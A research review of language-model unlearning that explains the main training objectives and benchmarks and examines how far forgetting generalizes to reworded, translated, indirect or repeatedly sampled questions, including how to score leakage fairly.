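# How far language model unlearning generalizes beyond the forget set

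## What is unlearning, and what would it mean for it to reach beyond the forget set?

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular data, or the ability to give out particular knowledge, from a trained model. Interest in it predates chatbots. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers began to ask what such a right could mean for a model already trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is still disputed whether the article applies to trained models at all.

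Large language models brought further motives for unlearning. These models learn from an enormous collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and in doing so they memorize some passages and absorb many facts. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the resulting worries: a model may output someone's social security number, reproduce text from the Harry Potter novels, or help a user past an obstacle in developing a biological weapon.

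A database row is easy to delete because it is stored in one place, but a language model's knowledge is spread across numerical parameters that nobody can read fact by fact. The one sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model from scratch without that document. Researchers often call this the gold standard, but it discards all the earlier training and would have to be repeated as new deletion requests arrive. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people whose requests arrive 31 days apart. The company has 30 days to meet each request, so it cannot handle them together. Practical methods therefore start from the existing model and train it a little further, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced.

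This extra training uses two sets of text. The *forget set* holds the texts or question-answer pairs used to train the model to forget. The *retain set* holds material whose knowledge the model must keep, and researchers use it to limit unwanted forgetting during training, to check for it afterwards, or both. In theory, the retain set is all the training data outside the forget set. For a real language model that is far too much text to use, so researchers have to choose a sample.

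Four common test beds fill these sets very differently. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, trained models on all the pairs, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors while keeping the rest. The MUSE benchmark (Lee and colleagues) has one part built on the Harry Potter books, with a fan encyclopedia about the series as the retain set, and another built on BBC news articles. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) starts from RWKU, which targets 200 famous real people whom models learned about in ordinary training.

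The fourth is WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are kept out of unlearning training and used only as the test. For biology, the forget set consists of scientific papers. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted methods that could remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge using only limited samples of it, so a method that works only on the texts it trained on would fail the test.

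### What the training objectives do

Nearly all the methods in this literature change the quantity that the extra training minimizes. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, π₀(y|x) for the same probability in the original model, and E_F and E_R for averages over the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent (GA) minimizes

$$L_{GA} = E_F[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

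which drives down the probability of the forget answers. Ordinary training raises the probability of each training text in many small steps, and GA takes those steps in the opposite direction. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. As the probability nears zero its logarithm heads for minus infinity, and the steps do not shrink even when the answer has long since gone. Zhang and colleagues found that a model under GA soon loses its general usefulness and produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, show an example: asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, a model after GA replied with the word "always" over and over.

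GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a weight λ that sets how much the counterweight matters:

$$L_{GradDiff} = E_F[\log \pi(y|x)] - \lambda\, E_R[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on GA itself. With r = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since unlearning began, it minimizes

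$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, E_F[\log(1 + r^{\beta})]$$

This quantity cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so NPO begins exactly as GA does. With β = 1, once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, the multiplier is about 0.02 and training on that answer has nearly stopped. Lee and colleagues use β = 0.1, where the same drop leaves a multiplier of about 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches GA.

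Refusal training goes about it from the other side and raises the probability of a reply such as "I don't know":

$$L_{refusal} = -E_F[\log \pi(\text{refusal}|x)] - E_R[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Maini and colleagues drew on a hundred phrasings of the refusal. Ye and colleagues call a method of this kind rejection tuning.

RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, leaves answers alone and works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* writes out its two terms. With a for the original model's activations at some chosen layer, a′ for those of the model in training, and a weight α between the terms,

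$$L_{RMU} = \lVert a'(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a'(x_R) - a(x_R) \rVert^2$$

Here u is a random direction, drawn once and kept fixed, and c is a large number. After unlearning, hazardous text x_F produces scrambled activations, while harmless text x_R produces roughly the same activations as before.

GA, GradDiff, NPO and refusal training operate on specific question-answer pairs, and RMU operates on specific passages. None of their objectives includes a term for the underlying fact. If forgetting extends to other ways of asking, that is because the model generalizes from its forget examples, and the objectives don't guarantee that it will.

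### One fact, many questions

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget this, and the forget set contains one question about it with its answer. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* around the Challenger disaster and three other topics (the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship). The direct, reverse and indirect questions below are theirs, and the others are made up to match.

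| Way of asking | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct question, as in training | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? |
| Rewording | How long had Challenger been in the air when it came apart? |
| Other format | Challenger broke apart ___ seconds after liftoff. Or: was it (A) 41, (B) 73, (C) 98 or (D) 120 seconds? |
| Reverse question | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? |
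| Other language | Combien de secondes après son décollage la navette Challenger s'est-elle désintégrée ? |
| Indirect question | After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? |

A person who had forgotten the figure would fail on every row where the figure is the answer. In a model, unlearning has to generalize to each row separately, and it could fail on any of them. In the multiple-choice version, the right output is the letter B, whose probability the unlearning did not target. In the reverse question, the figure appears in the prompt and the answer is "Challenger", a name the model has to keep for other purposes. The indirect question leaves out the name, so the model must first work out which disaster took place in January 1986.

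A model can sometimes reach the answer without using the forgotten sentence. If it still knows the clock times of the liftoff and the breakup, it can subtract one from the other to get 73.

The *reach* of unlearning is how far forgetting extends past the exact contents of the forget set. *Under-forgetting* occurs when reach falls short and the model still reveals the target knowledge under some wording, format, language or indirect question. Even when asked the original question, the model can give the same fact in different words. Li, Wang and colleagues used NPO to unlearn, among other things, the language in which an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes her books. The probability of the original full-sentence answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered the question correctly, saying that she mainly writes in English.

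### Where forgetting has to stop

It would be easy to make unlearning reach further if nothing else mattered, since a model that answers no questions leaks no facts. Li, Wang and colleagues define the aim with two conditions. The model should give low probability to the forget answers and their rephrasings, and its outputs on every other input should stay close to the original model's. The second condition is the difficult one, and it covers a very large set of inputs.

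Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric generalization problem. The model must forget a few facts however they are expressed, but keep everything else it knows, which is too much to list, so a training set can include only a small part of it. Their dataset tests for this with questions that resemble the Challenger questions in one respect but differ in substance. One is about the same shuttle but asks the year of its first flight. Another has the same form as the training question but asks how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters. A third shares only a word, and asks the depth of the Challenger Deep, in the ocean. A model that can no longer answer these questions has *over-forgotten*.

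The retain set therefore helps specify what the model should forget, as well as protecting what it should keep. Unless it contains near neighbors of the examples in the forget set, the training data leave open whether "Challenger" stands for one figure, one disaster, one spacecraft or every occurrence of the word. Peleg and colleagues even say that the retain set defines the effective forget set. If so, some of the unevenness in experimental results reflects choices about data that researchers made before applying any unlearning objective. Maini and colleagues have a ready-made retain set for their invented authors, but they concede that finding a suitable one for a real request will be a challenge.

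Sometimes the boundary is unclear even to the people drawing it. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who wants an image model to forget Spiderman. Removing only the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing everything that could contribute to a Spiderman, including spiders, comic books, the colors red and blue and the human form, would make the model forget him but also ruin it. A fact with a number in it, like the 73 seconds, is a much easier target, which is one reason so much of the experimental work uses such facts.

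### Two standards of success

Researchers hold unlearned models to two standards. The first, which we can call the retain-only standard, requires the model to behave like a *retain-only model*, meaning one trained without the forget set. Maini and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all aim for a model that is indistinguishable from this reference. The second, the no-reveal standard, requires the model never to reveal the facts it was meant to forget. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if no question about it, of any type or phrasing, elicits it. Bogen and colleagues draw a closely related distinction between removal, which concerns the influence of training data on the parameters, and suppression, which concerns outputs. They argue that neither guarantees the other.

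A model can meet the no-reveal standard and fail the retain-only one. Suppose it answers every question about the Challenger's flight by saying that it cannot verify the information. It reveals nothing, but a model that had never seen the figure would probably have given some number, perhaps a plausible one. Similarly, before Meta's Llama-2-7B had seen any of the invented authors, its answers about them had a word-overlap score of 0.36 against the correct ones. Training on the authors raised the score to 0.98. An unlearning method that lowers it to zero therefore leaves the model behaving differently from one that never saw the authors.

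This overshoot harms privacy. Lee and colleagues test for it with membership inference, an attack that uses a model's prediction error on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. An error that stays low reveals that the text was there, and so does one that has become abnormally high. In their example, someone who detects that a diagnostic model was trained on a patient's record can connect the patient with the disease, even if the model won't reproduce any of the record.

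Conversely, a model can meet the retain-only standard and still reveal the fact. Bogen and colleagues note that a model with no record of a given phone number may still generate it from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. They also describe a retrained model that has never seen a certain person's data but has seen data on many similar people. If a user supplies the person's address and demographic details, the model may correctly infer something about the person's health. The Challenger subtraction is another example if both clock times remain in the retain set.

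The right standard depends largely on the reason for unlearning. The retain-only standard is closer to the idea of erasing someone's data. It provides little protection against dangerous knowledge, because a model that never saw a hazardous procedure is still dangerous if it can derive the procedure from the chemistry it retained.

The test data also limit which standard of success researchers can use. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers put the target knowledge into the model themselves, so they can train a retain-only model for comparison. Models learned about the famous people in RWKU, the hazardous knowledge in WMDP and the Challenger disaster from the open web, so there is no such model to compare against, and researchers check whether the model still gives the answer. Peleg and colleagues treat a well-formed refusal as the ideal response, while on WMDP the lowest score to expect is 25 percent,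 the result of guessing among four options. TOFU's main test compares the probabilities that the unlearned model and the retain-only model assign to right and wrong answers. A model that has learned to decline but still has the knowledge can therefore do well on the Challenger questions and badly on TOFU.

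## How can one measure how widely a fact has been forgotten?

To measure how widely a fact has been forgotten, researchers have to use a *probe set*, a collection of test questions that cover the fact in ways the unlearning did not train on. Badly written questions can distort the results. Some are so easy to guess that a model seems to remember facts it never learned, and others are so confusing that a model seems to have forgotten facts it could still produce if asked clearly.

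SUITE, the dataset that Peleg and colleagues built around the Challenger disaster and three other topics, is a good worked example. They guarded against most of the known pitfalls and published the prompts they gave to the language models that wrote and graded the questions.

### Writing the questions

For each topic, Peleg and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to list 25 *atomic* facts, each containing a single detail, and then checked the list with ChatGPT and by hand. "The O-ring in the right-hand booster failed" counts as two facts, because a person could know which part failed without knowing which booster it was in.

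Many of their instructions rule out bad questions, such as any whose answer someone could pick from a short list (for example, which of the two boosters failed). Each question must also point to only one event. Challenger flew many missions, so a question about its pilot has to add "on its final flight". Describing it only as a shuttle lost with seven people aboard isn't enough, because that could also be Columbia. Answers can be at most four words long, and if the answer is a measurement, the question must include the unit.

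Each fact then becomes a direct, a reverse and an indirect question, as in the Challenger examples above. Each question has 15 variants (10 paraphrases and 5 fill-in-the-blank sentences). This gives 45 test questions per fact and 1,125 per topic.

Peleg and colleagues also train on part of SUITE, which improves forgetting for most methods, so they need to keep the training and test questions separate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants. If one model had written both, the two sets would share its habits of phrasing, and a model that had only learned to react to those habits would pass the test. The indirect questions appear only in the test and leave out the topic's name, so learning to withhold answers whenever a question contains "Challenger" doesn't help a model on them.

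A paraphrase can fail by changing the question. "How long did Challenger's last flight last?" looks like a rewording of the 73-second question, but a sensible person might give the time until the crew cabin hit the sea, minutes later. A model that misses such a question hasn't necessarily forgotten anything. An easy check is to ask the original model every paraphrase first. If it answers the plain question but misses the paraphrase, a miss on that paraphrase after unlearning isn't evidence of forgetting. It also helps to change one thing at a time. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, use 25 "atomic" kinds of paraphrase from a published classification, which makes it easier to see which change got the model to answer.

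### Checking what should have stayed

The test also needs questions that the model should still answer. For the Challenger topic, SUITE has 16 tiers of them, ordered from close to distant. Tier 0 covers the shuttle itself but not the disaster. Tier 1 is the loss of Columbia, tier 3 the Chernobyl accident, tier 10 the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and tier 15 the International Space Station. Tiers 0 to 10 have 50 questions each, half for training and half for testing. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, so they show whether protection learned on nearby topics extends to more distant ones.

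The order of the tiers is a matter of judgment. Gemini generated it and people corrected it, and it places the Hindenburg (tier 8) closer to Challenger than the Apollo 11 mission (tier 14). Peleg and colleagues concede that a developer with one model to unlearn would do better to use that model to find the related topics. They still consider graded distance an advance on earlier benchmarks, including RippleBench. RippleBench plots accuracy against distance, but they think it leaves unclear whether forget and retain facts overlap.

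Forgetting can also spread to questions that resemble the forget questions only on the surface, so SUITE includes look-alikes such as the earlier ones about Usain Bolt and the Challenger Deep. To make look-alikes that share only a sentence form, Peleg and colleagues had a model keep the structure of each forget question and swap in an unrelated subject. Other look-alikes share only a word, such as the question of which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear twice. If a model could answer that question before unlearning but fails afterwards, it is reacting to the word.

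### Worst-case scoring and its arithmetic

Each fact has 45 questions, so scoring it requires a rule for combining the answers. Peleg and colleagues apply the no-reveal standard through *worst-case scoring*, which counts a fact as remembered if any answer reveals it. They ask the questions both on their own and after some retain questions with answers, because such examples can lead a model to answer. The strict rule suits the purpose because a person who wants the fact needs only one wording that works. It can also change the result completely. In one of their tests, an RMU model revealed 4 percent of the Challenger facts when they counted only variants of the direct questions, and 100 percent when they counted all three types. For the retain questions, they take the plain average.

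Worst-case scoring has a cost, which a little probability makes clear. If each of n questions reveals a fact with probability p, and the questions are independent, then at least one of them reveals it with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance per question | 1 question | 15 questions | 45 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| 5% | 5% | 54% | 90% |
| 25% | 25% | 99% | over 99.9% |

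A model that leaks a fact 5 percent of the time on any one question will probably leak it at least once in 15 questions. To keep the overall chance at 5 percent, the chance of a leak on each question would have to be at most about 0.34 percent. Worst-case scores from benchmarks with different numbers of questions are therefore not comparable, and adding questions can only make a method look worse.

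Real questions about one fact are not independent. If all 15 always succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one succeeds would stay at 5 percent, compared with 54 percent if they were independent. For questions that tend to succeed together, the chance is somewhere in between, so one cannot calculate the chance that a single question succeeds from a worst-case score without knowing how strongly the answers are correlated.

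The bottom row shows four-option multiple choice. A model that guesses at random, independently each time, will pick the right letter at least once in 15 tries about 99 percent of the time, so worst-case scoring would record nearly every fact as remembered. One remedy is to require more correct answers. Random guessing gets 8 or more of 15 right less than 2 percent of the time, so 8 correct answers would be good evidence that the model remembers the fact. But that threshold would miss a fact that comes out under only one particular wording, which is the kind of case worst-case scoring is meant to catch.

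SUITE avoids the problem by using open answers. The judge, another language model, marks a fact as revealed only if the answer adds something that was not already in the question and that nobody could have guessed. For example, "about 73 seconds" counts, but "about a minute" does not. If a model declines to answer but then gives the answer anyway, the judge marks the fact as leaked on a forget question and the knowledge as lost on a retain question.

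### What did the original model know?

A forget score means little unless researchers also ask the original model the same questions, because it may not have known some of the facts to begin with. When Peleg and colleagues asked only direct questions, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct revealed 71 percent of the facts in SUITE's four topics before any unlearning. A test with only direct questions would therefore have shown 29 percent of the facts as forgotten before anyone had tried to remove them. Across all three question types, the model revealed 95 percent.

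Much of that increase comes from the reverse questions, on which the model scored 91 percent. That score calls for some caution, because the answer to nearly all of these questions is "Challenger". A model that had forgotten the 73-second figure could still name the best-known shuttle to break apart after launch.

Scores on the retain questions also need to be compared with the original model's. The original Llama model got only 53 percent of them right, so a score of 50 percent after unlearning is a small loss, though it would look poor on its own.

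### Measuring against a model that never saw the data

Where a retain-only model is available, researchers can do better than a before-and-after comparison. Skow and colleagues train such models for invented authors from TOFU and material from another benchmark, in many languages. They define *residual access* as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retain-only}}}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}} - p_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

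where each p is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers, and the fine-tuned model is the one that learned the facts and has not yet unlearned them. R is 1 if unlearning has achieved nothing and 0 if the model matches one that never saw the facts.

A hypothetical example shows why the denominator matters. Suppose an unlearned model gives the right answer a probability of 0.14 in both English and French, and the retain-only model gives it 0.10 in both. If the fine-tuned model gave it 0.90 in English and 0.30 in French, then R is 0.05 in English and 0.20 in French, so four times as large a share of the French knowledge has survived even though the raw scores are identical.

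R can also go below zero, which means that the model gives the right answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it. Skow and colleagues found this with GradDiff, which removed 110.5 percent of the gap between the fine-tuned and the retain-only model, averaged over questions asked and answered in other languages. By the retain-only standard this is a failure, and this kind of failure can reveal that a fact was in the training data.

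The formula breaks down when the fine-tuned model barely learned the fact, because the denominator is then close to zero and R can take almost any value. Skow and colleagues therefore report how many languages gave real access to begin with, which they define as a probability of at least 0.10 for the right answer and a gain of at least 0.05 from fine-tuning. About 65 percent of languages met both thresholds for two of their three model families, but only 30 percent did for Llama.

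### Stopping every method at the same point

Even with a good reference model, the result of a comparison between methods can be decided by how long or how aggressively each one was trained. On the Challenger topic, Peleg and colleagues raised GradDiff's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the share of facts the model revealed fell from 40 percent to zero. Retain accuracy also fell, from 45.8 to 41.4 percent. Depending on which rate was tested, GradDiff could seem to forget too little or raise concerns about what else it erased.

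Skow and colleagues address this with *matched forgetting*. They save the model at short intervals during unlearning and measure how much of the gap to the retain-only model it has closed on the languages in the forget set. They keep the earliest version that has closed at least 95 percent of the gap on average and at least 90 percent in each of those languages. They then test that version on languages left out of the forget set. Because the models being compared have all forgotten the forget set equally well, differences on the held-out questions show how far each method's forgetting generalizes.

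Skow and colleagues measure forgetting by the probability of one exact answer, which can miss rewordings of it. They therefore also have a language model read the generated answers and sort them into full leaks, partial leaks, mixtures of languages and gibberish.

Peleg and colleagues instead tuned each method for its best trade-off. They tuned on the Challenger topic, using scores that include the indirect questions. The Challenger results may therefore make every method look slightly better than it is, and the other three topics give a cleaner test.

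### When nonsense passes for forgetting

A test that only looks for the right answer counts gibberish as successful forgetting, so Peleg and colleagues had their judge count gibberish separately. After they unlearned the four topics one after another on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 84 percent of GradDiff's answers to forget questions were gibberish, compared with 25 percent of NPO's. To check the judge, they gave 278 of these answers to human readers, who disagreed with it on four. The researchers' own refusal-based method, JensUn++, produced no gibberish, as one would expect from a method that trains the model to reply with a fixed, grammatical sentence.

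A multiple-choice test can miss that a model has started producing gibberish, because the model only has to pick a letter. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a model after using NPO to remove the hazardous biology in WMDP. It scored 26 percent, almost exactly what guessing would give, so the unlearning looked perfectly successful. But when the model could write out its answers, it wrote gibberish. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that more than 90 percent of the time. They take this as another sign of over-forgetting, but it is weaker evidence than the gibberish, because a developer would want the model to decline hazardous questions.

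### Asking the same question many times

Unlike the tests described so far, which vary the question, Reisizadeh and colleagues sample several answers to the same question. Most unlearning tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to its probability. If a fact has become the second most probable answer, it never appears under greedy decoding, but a user who presses "regenerate" often enough will see it.

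Their measure, Leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers to the same question:

$$\text{Leak@}k = E\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

Each S is a score between 0 and 1 for how well one answer matches the correct one. If the score is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, this is the same arithmetic as before, and a 1 percent chance of a leak in each answer grows to about 72 percent over 128 answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't have to draw a fresh batch for every k. They draw 200 answers to each question and, if c of them leak, compute

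$$1 - \binom{200-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{200}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random k of the 200 include at least one leak.

When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from the model's full range of tokens on TOFU, leakage rose with k for every unlearning method they tested. This is partly because a fact often depends on one token. In one example, the model rarely begins its answer with "1", but when it does, the rest of "13 years" becomes very likely. But when they restricted the model to the few most probable tokens, which together made up 20 percent of the probability, leakage hardly grew with k.

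*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) had already found such a gap using average leakage. Unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. The gap depended on the method, and for GA the average over samples matched the greedy score.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting is too strong, given their own results for the retain-only model. The table gives Leak@k for a small Llama model on TOFU's forget questions. An answer scores 1 if it implies the correct answer. The last column applies the residual-access formula to the scores for 128 answers.

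| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers | Residual access at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 1 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.47 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.109 | 0.552 | −0.27 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | −2.20 |

The retain-only model, which had never seen the invented authors, got a typical question right at least once in 128 tries about 62 percent of the time (0.622). NPO scored 0.745, and only the part above 0.622 is evidence of memory. BLUR-NPO scored 0.552, less than the retain-only model, so its score is not evidence that it failed to forget.

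Lucky guesses probably explain much of this. In another of their examples, based on a BBC news story, the model is asked which number will replace 666 on a bus route to the Polish town of Hel. The retain-only model's greedy answer was a string of meaningless codes, but one of 64 sampled answers gave the correct number, 669. A new route number is likely to be close to the old one, and 64 tries can cover many nearby numbers.

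Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which repeatedly samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds to the forget set any that reveal the information being unlearned. RULE is nearly perfect by the no-reveal standard, but the model it produces is further from the retain-only model than that of any other method in the table.

### Testing the measures themselves

Many papers on unlearning compute their scores directly on the forget texts, for example by checking that each text has become improbable to the model, instead of asking it about the facts. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Erasure Illusion* whether such scores also hold for other texts with related content.

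One study began by training Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction. It then used NPO to unlearn one novel and scored sentences from the fan fiction with a membership inference measure. Fan-fiction sentences appeared less forgotten the further they lay from the novel's sentences in the model's internal representation. Someone unlearning a novel for copyright reasons would presumably want the fan fiction to become unfamiliar too.

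Fan fiction doesn't exist for every forget set, so Jia and colleagues generate substitutes, which they call surrogates. They train a copy of the original model further on the forget set, then have the model repeatedly rephrase sentences, favoring words that are more likely under the copy and moving each sentence away from the forget set in the internal representation. They keep a sentence only if the extra training made it clearly more probable, it lies far enough from its nearest neighbors in the forget set, and it reads fluently. This leaves about 100 sentences that a model could plausibly have learned from the forget set but that don't closely resemble it.

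They ran this on three models, three forget sets (a recent novel, toxic online comments and the biology part of WMDP) and two unlearning methods, NPO and RMU, which gave 18 unlearned models. They computed seven measures on each, including the probability of the text, three membership inference scores and a test that partly reverses the unlearning. They called a measure inconsistent if its average on the surrogates differed from its average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 comparisons, or 61.1 percent. The count was 38 of 42 for the novel, 22 of 42 for the biology texts and 17 of 42 for the toxic comments. The surrogates looked less forgotten than the forget set in 68 of the 77 cases and more forgotten in the other nine, mostly on a measure that compares a text's probability with how well a standard program compresses it.

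The 61.1 percent figure depends on how far away the surrogates have to be. Jia and colleagues set the minimum at 1.5 times the average distance within the forget set. When they lowered the multiplier to 1 on Llama-3-8B, the gaps shrank and some nearly vanished. They would accept that they looked for sentences on which the measures would disagree, since a single good counterexample is enough to show that a measure is unreliable.

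Whether this is a good counterexample depends on whether the surrogates carry the forget set's content. Jia and colleagues checked this for the novel by sorting sentences into topics. Judged by shared vocabulary, 87 percent of the surrogates fell into the novel's five largest topics. A second tool, which uses a language model, placed 63 percent of them outside all the novel's topics. When they ran that tool on the novel and the retain set together, 90 percent of the surrogates fell into topics made up mostly of sentences from the novel. So the surrogates are closer to the novel than to the other training texts, but a sentence can share a novel's vocabulary and style without depending on its events.

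Jia and colleagues also omit the baseline that changed the interpretation of the Leak@k results, a retain-only model, because retraining a large language model is too expensive. Without it, a high probability for a surrogate sentence could mean that the unlearned model still holds content from the novel, or that the sentence is ordinary fantasy prose to which any model would assign a high probability. Their filters make the second explanation more likely because they discard sentences to which the original model assigns a low probability. However, the novel came out after Llama-3-8B's training data ends, and the researchers added it themselves, so they could have trained a second copy on everything except the novel and its fan fiction and scored the same hundred sentences with it.

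## Does the fact come back when the question is reworded?

The mildest test of how far unlearning generalizes rewords a question but keeps its language, type and answer the same. Some studies find that unlearned facts often come back under rewording, and others find almost no difference. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how many rewordings the researchers tried and how they combined the answers.

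### The worst of nine rewordings

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) re-tested RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, on Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. They made the model unlearn ten people at once, then asked it short factual questions about them. Three small language models, instructed to keep the meaning and add no information, each wrote three rewordings of every question. (A caption in the paper gives 15 rewordings, the number used for another dataset.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was correct.

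The table gives the percentage of facts that each model revealed. The third column counts a fact if any of the nine rewordings revealed it. The last column is stricter still, because each rewording also comes after three randomly chosen items from the retain set. DPO, the method from which NPO derives, trains the model to prefer a replacement answer over the original.

| Model | Original question | Any of nine rewordings | Rise | Also with retain items in the prompt |
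|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.1 | 74.0 | 12.9 | 78.6 |
| GA | 40.5 | 61.1 | 20.6 | 68.7 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 42.0 | 17.6 | 50.4 |
| DPO | 28.2 | 38.9 | 10.7 | 42.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 22.1 |

Every method looks worse when tested with nine rewordings. But the recall score also rises by 12.9 points for a model that had not undergone unlearning, because it knew some facts that it failed to produce when asked in the original words. Only a rise beyond those 12.9 points counts against unlearning, and that excess is 7.7 points for GA, 4.7 for NPO and nothing for DPO or GradDiff. The percentages are consistent with a test of 131 questions, so the excess would be ten questions for GA and six for NPO.

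Subtraction is a crude comparison because it treats GradDiff's rise from zero the same as the original model's rise from 61 percent. Another measure is the share of the original model's score that remains after unlearning, calculated separately for the original questions and the rewordings. For NPO, this share is 40 percent on the original questions and 57 percent on the rewordings. It rises from 66 to 83 percent for GA, from 46 to 53 percent for DPO and from zero to about 15 percent for GradDiff. On this measure, all four methods look weaker when the wording varies. GradDiff is the most informative case because the original questions suggested that nothing was left.

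GradDiff's 22.1 percent in the last column needs caution because the rewordings revealed 11.5 percent of the facts on their own and 8.4 percent after retain items, which is at most 19.9 percent together. On the same strict score, the model revealed 74.8 percent of the facts after refusal training, 67.9 percent when the researchers only gave it unlearning instructions in the prompt, and 42.7 percent after SimNPO. It revealed 6.1 percent after JensUn, the researchers' own method, which trains the model toward a fixed reply such as "No idea". JensUn also lowered the model's accuracy on questions about related people from 60.8 to 42.4 percent.

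RWKU also has fill-in-the-blank items, and the original model's score on these rose by 27.7 points, from 58.4 to 86.1 percent, when they were reworded. This was partly because the rewordings often changed the format too. In one example, a model completed "Bruce Lee was born on November 27, ___" with 1882, but gave the correct year, 1940, when the item became a "when" question. None of the four unlearned models in the table gained as much as the original. NPO kept 58 percent of the original model's score before rewording and 57 percent after, while DPO's share fell. Seen alone, NPO's raw rise of 15.7 points would look like a failure of unlearning.

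### When the unlearning trained on the question itself

The RWKU forget set consists of passages about the ten people, so the model was not trained on the original questions during unlearning either. The results show how much recall of the surviving knowledge varies with wording, but they can't show whether forgetting is specific to the question used in training.

Singh and colleagues tested this with their Lesser-Known Facts dataset, which has 100 forget questions about the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and three other historical topics. They ran unlearning on the questions themselves, then tested 15 rewordings of each. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 46 percent of the original questions correctly, and it gave the right answer to at least one rewording for 72 percent of the facts. After five passes through the forget set with the unlearning method RMU, those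 figures fell to 10 and 46 percent. About a fifth of the model's knowledge therefore survived as measured by the original questions, and nearly two-thirds as measured by the rewordings.

Longer training narrowed the gap. After 60 passes, still without any rewordings in training, the RMU model revealed 14 percent of the facts under the worst of 15 rewordings, NPO revealed 1 percent and GradDiff none. So at least part of the large gap after five passes seems to come from stopping unlearning early, when the answer was improbable enough to disappear from the response to one wording of the question but not to all of them. The extra training lowered NPO's accuracy on the retain questions to 16 percent, compared with 53 percent for the original model.

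### Which rewordings leave most behind

Some rewordings are much better than others at bringing out an answer. Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reword TOFU's English questions in up to 25 ways, including a control that leaves the question unchanged. They compared each pair of rewordings on the questions that existed in both forms, and the form for which the model assigned the correct answer a higher likelihood won. Each kind's score is the percentage of these comparisons that it won. Nine kinds had enough questions to be ranked. The scores below are averages over three model families, before and after unlearning with SimNPO.

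| Kind of rewording | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb construction | 28 | 77.7 | 67.6 |
| Clauses nested differently | 63 | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| Different sentence form, such as a request instead of a question | 100 | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| Standard synonym | 91 | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| Synonym that works in this context | 92 | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| Information rearranged across clauses | 89 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
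| One word for several, or the reverse | 61 | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| Active for passive voice, or the reverse | 26 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Different word order | 80 | 37.6 | 41.7 |

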